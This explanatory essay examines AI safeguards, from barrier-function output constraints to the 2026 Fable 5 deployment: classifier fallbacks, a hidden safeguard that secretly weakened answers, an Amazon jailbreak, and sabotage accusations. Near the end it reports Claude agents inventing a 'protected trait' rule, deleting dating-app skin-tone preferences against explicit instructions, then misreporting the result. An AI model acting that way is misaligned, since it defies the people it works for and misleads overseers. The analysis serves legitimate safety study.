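None of the final outputs in the main experiments broke its rule, although the software doesn't exactly implement the method the theorem covers. It approximates the barrier function by a straight line at each step, which makes the correction easy to calculate. The paper gives no limit on how much the resulting error can accumulate over a whole run. To deal with this, a developer can evaluate $h$ on each finished output and discard any that fail.

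The late corrections also matter more than the argument about early ones suggests. Switching off the corrections for the last 30% of the process left the window in place but removed its fine lines. Switching them off for the last 60% also removed the view through the window.

A more serious limitation is that many current image models, including Stable Diffusion, work on a compressed version of the picture and decode it at the end. In a trial with Stable Diffusion, the required window came out blurred and in the wrong colours. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which doesn't translate exactly between the two versions. That explanation seems incomplete, because they evaluated the barrier function on the decoded picture, which would have complied if the condition had held at the last step. Either the straight-line approximation failed or the decoder couldn't produce the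 exact window.

### Valid form and acceptable content

A correctly formatted record can still contain false information. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none filled in more than 80.4% of the values correctly. In a smaller test on 115 items from audio sources, enforcing the schema raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of valid outputs from 86.0% to 95.6%, but its share of correct values only from 23.7% to 27.0%. A schema can restrict the dose given by the pharmacy's assistant to a whole number of tablets between 1 and 8, but it can't ensure that the assistant chooses correctly between 2 and 4 for this customer.

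Harm is even harder to define formally. A formal rule can be checked only against the text, but the same dose can be normal for an adult and lethal for a child. There is no agreed formal definition of "harmless" that could settle such cases.

Gadginmath and colleagues tried to get around this by using classifiers as barrier functions for unsuitable images. The classifiers sometimes rated unsafe images as safe with high confidence, so the software made no correction. With a classifier as the barrier, the theorem would guarantee only that an image gets a good score from the classifier, which has the same false positives and misses as an ordinary filter.

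## Coarse and fine safeguards in one deployment

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters it knew were too broad. It also tried a hidden safeguard against one kind of work and withdrew it within days. In August it narrowed the biology filter, and it later trained some limits into the weights of a successor, Fable 5.2. Each choice shifted the burden of the safeguards from one group of users to another.

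### One model, two sets of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released a single model under two names, Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners that defend critical software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two configurations have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing model).

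When one of these classifiers flagged a request, the system handed it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete such high-risk requests. This fallback is as coarse as an ordinary filter, because Fable 5 handles either the whole request or none of it, but the user still gets an answer.

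How much a user loses from the fallback depends on the gap between the two models. A student who asks why a program crashes on a long password will probably get an equally good answer from Opus 4.8, but a security team tracing a subtle flaw through a large codebase loses the ability it chose Fable 5 for. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), while Fable 5, with its classifiers on, scored about the same as Opus 4.8. In cybersecurity, the fallback removed most of the new model's advantage for both attackers and defenders.

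The response to a flag also depended on where the person was using the model. Anthropic's own apps switched models automatically and showed a notice naming the model that had answered. When other software called Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface, the system by default blocked the flagged request and returned a category of reason. The developer could then choose to have Opus answer instead. If the pharmacy had built its assistant this way and overlooked that option, a customer's question about a medicine could have returned an error.

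Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. If a session contains ten requests and each has the same independent risk, a 5% share of affected sessions means that the classifiers flag about 0.5% of requests, compared with 0.05% of traffic for Anthropic's earlier production system for weapons-related content. As with earlier filters, there are large differences between subjects that the average doesn't show.

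### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Many of these false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to catch some requests it knows are likely to be benign. The company calls this band of requests a "safety margin", and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin helps against jailbreaks because many of them disguise a request only slightly. The scores in this example are invented:

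| Request | Harm score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain what a firewall does | 0.05 | Fable 5 answers | Fable 5 answers |
| Find the bug in this login page | 0.30 | Fable 5 answers | Fallback |
| Write a working exploit | 0.90 | Fallback | Fallback |
| The same exploit request, disguised | 0.40 | Fable 5 answers | Fallback |

The disguised request gets past the higher threshold. The lower threshold catches it, but also sends the harmless login bug to the weaker model. A better classifier could separate the two requests, but Anthropic didn't yet have one that it trusted. The company writes in the system card that it put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and would improve precision afterwards.

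Users quickly noticed the cybersecurity and biology filters. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, reported that examples of them were spreading online and that they seemed "quite sensitive", but considered them defensible because they notified people when they had triggered. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary on LessWrong, reported hardly any encounters with them. Both experiences are plausible if the blocks are concentrated in a few subjects.

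Anthropic's defence was that it would otherwise have had to hold the model back from everyone. This argument is reasonable for most customers, who got a better model earlier and gave up little. It is weaker for people whose subject fell inside the margin, because they bore nearly all the drawbacks of the early launch.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

The original system card also described the hidden safeguard against work on frontier language models. Unlike the classifiers, this safeguard would leave the request with Fable 5 and weaken its answers without telling the user. Anthropic listed steering as a possible method. The targeted work included pretraining pipelines (the systems that run a model's first and largest round of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic replaced the passage on 11 June, but Willison (2026) preserves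 the original wording.

News outlets disagreed on whether this ever happened. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* described it as something Anthropic "had planned", while Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the model was already refusing such tasks or giving worse answers to them. Later, in November, a member of Anthropic's communications team acknowledged that the company had limited answers to some AI research tasks during Fable 5's first two days, which supports Engadget's account.

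Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. The company's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would also stop those most willing to break the terms. Anthropic also had an obvious commercial motive, and one heading in the revised card still refers to "competitive use safeguards". The LessWrong commentary suggested that both motives played a part and described both as legitimate, but it called the secrecy a serious mistake.

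The case for secrecy was about precision. Anthropic's explanation, which Willison quotes, was that people can probe a visible safeguard, so a hidden one can be narrower. Suppose a classifier misses one disguised request in ten. A user who sees every block can reword the request and try again, and after 20 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

To keep that chance down to 10%, the classifier could miss only a share $p$ of disguised requests, where

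$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.9, \qquad p \approx 0.005$$

That is about one in 190 instead of one in ten. Reaching that rate with the same classifier requires a much lower threshold, which flags many more harmless requests. If the safeguard is hidden, a user who gets a mediocre answer can't easily tell whether the safeguard acted or the model did badly, so the user learns less from each attempt. This is why Anthropic expected more false positives once it made the safeguard visible.

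The argument is otherwise sound, but it assumes that the people Anthropic was worried about couldn't detect the difference. A well-funded laboratory could give the same task to several models, or train a model with the code and see how well it worked. A graduate student probably couldn't afford to, so secrecy would have worked best against the users who posed the least risk.

It would also have hidden the classifier's mistakes from Anthropic, because users can't report a mistake when they can't see that the safeguard has acted.

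Users objected mainly to the deception. Engadget reported that researchers also worried about having paid for tokens from a model that wasn't doing what they expected. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the approach "shockingly hostile". Besides wasting money, a researcher who trusts a weakened answer may build an experiment on it and draw the wrong conclusion.

Anthropic apologised and told WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but made it visible, so a flagged request now fell back to an Opus model like the others. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals altogether.

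The revision also made the system card easier to interpret. Anthropic deleted a footnote about the alignment of models running under the earlier safeguard because it no longer applied. A steered or retrained model may behave differently from the one the company tested, as the research on side effects found. With a visible fallback, every answer is attributed to the model that produced it.

### What the July fix cost

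On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models, barring foreign nationals from using them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The suspension lasted until 1 July for Fable 5.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. It reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

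By that account, the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the bypass in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. So programmers lost some access to Fable 5, while attackers could, on Anthropic's own evidence, get what the classifier blocked from a weaker model. The fix may well have been necessary to satisfy the government, but it probably added little security.

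The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, not how the classifier would perform against a new one. Anthropic also reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false positives. 9to5Google's *Claude Fable 5 is making a dramatic return with ‘extraordinarily strong’ safeguards* suggested that the returning model "might just be Opus 4.8 in a mask". That could be nearly true for someone who works on security all day, but it poorly describes the model for anyone whose requests never trigger a classifier.

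Anthropic drew a more useful lesson from the episode when it proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily others can find it

Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. With such a scale, a company or government could respond to a minor bypass with a small correction instead of withdrawing the whole model. The companies would still have to agree on the scores, and a developer has an incentive to rate its own model's jailbreaks as minor.

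### Narrowing the biology filter

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that it did so because much work in biology is dual-use. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

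On 7 August the company released a narrower classifier. To make it, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe the harmless uses in much more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

This is the clearest measured improvement in Fable 5's safeguards, but the 85% drop covers all fallbacks, including the correct ones. Suppose there were 1,000 fallbacks before the update, 100 of them on requests that Anthropic wanted to catch, and 150 fallbacks afterwards. If the new classifier still catches all 100, false positives have fallen 94%, from 900 to 50. If it catches only 70, false positives have fallen to 80, and 30 risky requests now reach Fable 5. Anthropic writes that the new classifier "would still generally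 trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate, so the 85% figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better accuracy and how much from a looser boundary.

The benefits were also uneven. Anthropic expected patients to see far fewer fallbacks when asking about symptoms or laboratory results, and students and doctors to get more help. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. The pharmacy customer's question about side effects would now probably stay with Fable 5, but the hospital pharmacist's equally legitimate question about a toxic dose might still go to the weaker model.

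By then Claude Opus 5 was the weaker model used as the fallback for biology. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude Debuts Another Opus* that Anthropic judged it less dangerous in the life sciences and let it answer such questions without a fallback of its own. In cybersecurity, however, Opus 5 was capable enough to need its own safeguard, and requests that its classifiers flagged went to Opus 4.8. A fallback works only while the developer keeps a model that is useful but not dangerous in the field, and each improvement in its cheaper models makes such a model harder to keep.

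Opus 5's cybersecurity check runs a probe and then a second model, the same two stages Anthropic had tested on weapons-related content. It restricts some cybersecurity tasks rather than the whole subject, so users may scan source code for vulnerabilities but not generate exploits. Fallbacks are less frequent than on Fable 5, but the check covers everything the model reads, including files, search results and connected tools, so a document the user didn't write can trigger one.

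### Control by who asks

A classifier that sees only the request can't distinguish two people who send the same words for different reasons, however well it reads them. Suppose 10,000 members of the public and 10,000 vetted security engineers ask for a working exploit, and one in 100 of the public intends harm, compared with one in 10,000 of the engineers. Answering everyone would help 100 attackers in the first group and one in the second. The system needs to know who sent a request to account for this difference in risk.

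Anthropic has used this information from the start, by giving its partners Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted. It kept the division in September, when it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It has also introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. The programme offers finer control than the choice between Fable and Mythos, because it changes the safeguards for one field and one profession.

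OpenAI gives only selected users access to the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. It can also restrict dual-use help for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Two users who make the same request can therefore get different levels of help because of who they are.

For a verified professional, this is the most precise control described here, since it removes the false positives without weakening the filter for anyone else. It leaves out legitimate users who can't prove what they do. A biologist at a large institute can probably get a letter from an employer more easily than an independent researcher or a student can. Someone who steals a verified account also gets its privileges. The export controls showed the problem with making a company sort users by something it can't check.

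Control by identity also fails completely if someone steals the model. Anthropic writes in the system card that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of reaching the unsafeguarded biological capabilities of Mythos 5, for example by stealing the weights. The classifiers and the list of vetted partners are separate from the weights, so neither would restrict the thief. A limit trained into the weights would still apply to the stolen copy, although the thief might be able to remove it with further training.

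### Limits trained into Fable 5.2

Anthropic did train such limits into Fable 5.2, but for AI development instead of biology. It acknowledges using training to reduce some abilities that could speed up AI development, and it maintains in the model's documentation that ordinary programming is unaffected. The Romanian technology site Playtech relayed these statements from TechCrunch's report on the dispute that followed in November, in *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*.

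The dispute began when developers accused Claude of deliberately sabotaging their work. The entrepreneur Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude models sabotaged AI research at every stage and that, when he confronted them, they called it a mistake. He built a tool, DoNotSabotage, to keep AI research tasks away from Claude. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reported that the complaints went beyond AI research.

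Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reproduces the evidence that came with two of the accusations. An artist known as Astropulse compared two small image models for pixel art. The one Claude helped build still produced broken figures after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean figures after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored explicit instructions and built something other than what it had described.

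The other came from Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating service Keeper. His engineers had told Claude to keep all of members' preferences about looks, including skin tone, unless a preference reduced accuracy. According to the timeline he published, one of Claude's helper agents (copies of the model that work on parts of a task) labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside, and another soon set aside skin tone too. Claude later told an engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay, but an agent deleted them within hours. About 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. Some also lost unrelated preferences, such as a wish for blue eyes in the same sentence.

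Anthropic's Edwin Arbus replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed some of the cases to excessive caution, saying that in long tasks the model can fixate on rules it made up, and that Anthropic sees this in its own projects. The company also distinguishes between limiting what a model can do and secretly damaging a customer's project.

Keeper's timeline fits this explanation fairly well. One agent introduced a rule that nobody had asked for, and others treated it as settled. The case is poor evidence that the limits in Fable 5.2 cause sabotage, because the record of the code change lists Opus 5.5 as co-author, not Fable 5.2, and a dating service has little to do with frontier AI development. If the timeline is accurate, the case does show a different failure, in which Claude broke an explicit instruction and gave the people in charge a false impression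 of the result.

Kozloski's claim about intent is also weaker because he asked Neon, a competitor's model, whether Claude had sabotaged the code, and that question encourages a yes. Claude's apologies are weak evidence too, as Cmpnd founder Drew Breunig pointed out, because a chatbot may accept blame even for a justified decision. Astropulse's comparison is more relevant to AI development, but it covers one project with each model, and ordinary programming mistakes could produce the same gap.

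Anthropic's denial doesn't settle the matter either. Whatever the intent, training that weakens one ability can weaken others, as the experiments on warmth and the goblin case showed, so the claim that ordinary programming is unaffected needs measurements. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, cites a system card in which Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. That second-hand figure doesn't show whether the model quit because of a trained limit or because it gives up too early. A proper test would compare Fable 5.2 with an otherwise identical model without the limits, which only Anthropic is likely to have. Both models would do the same projects many times, and reviewers would judge the code without knowing which model wrote it.

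The company's record made the suspicion easier to believe. It disclosed the limits in Fable 5.2 in the model's documentation, but it had also disclosed June's hidden safeguard in a system card, and users had objected because nothing told them when the safeguard was acting on their work. A trained limit has the same drawback. A developer who gets a bad training script from Fable 5.2 can't tell whether the cause is the limit, a rule the model made up, or an ordinary mistake.
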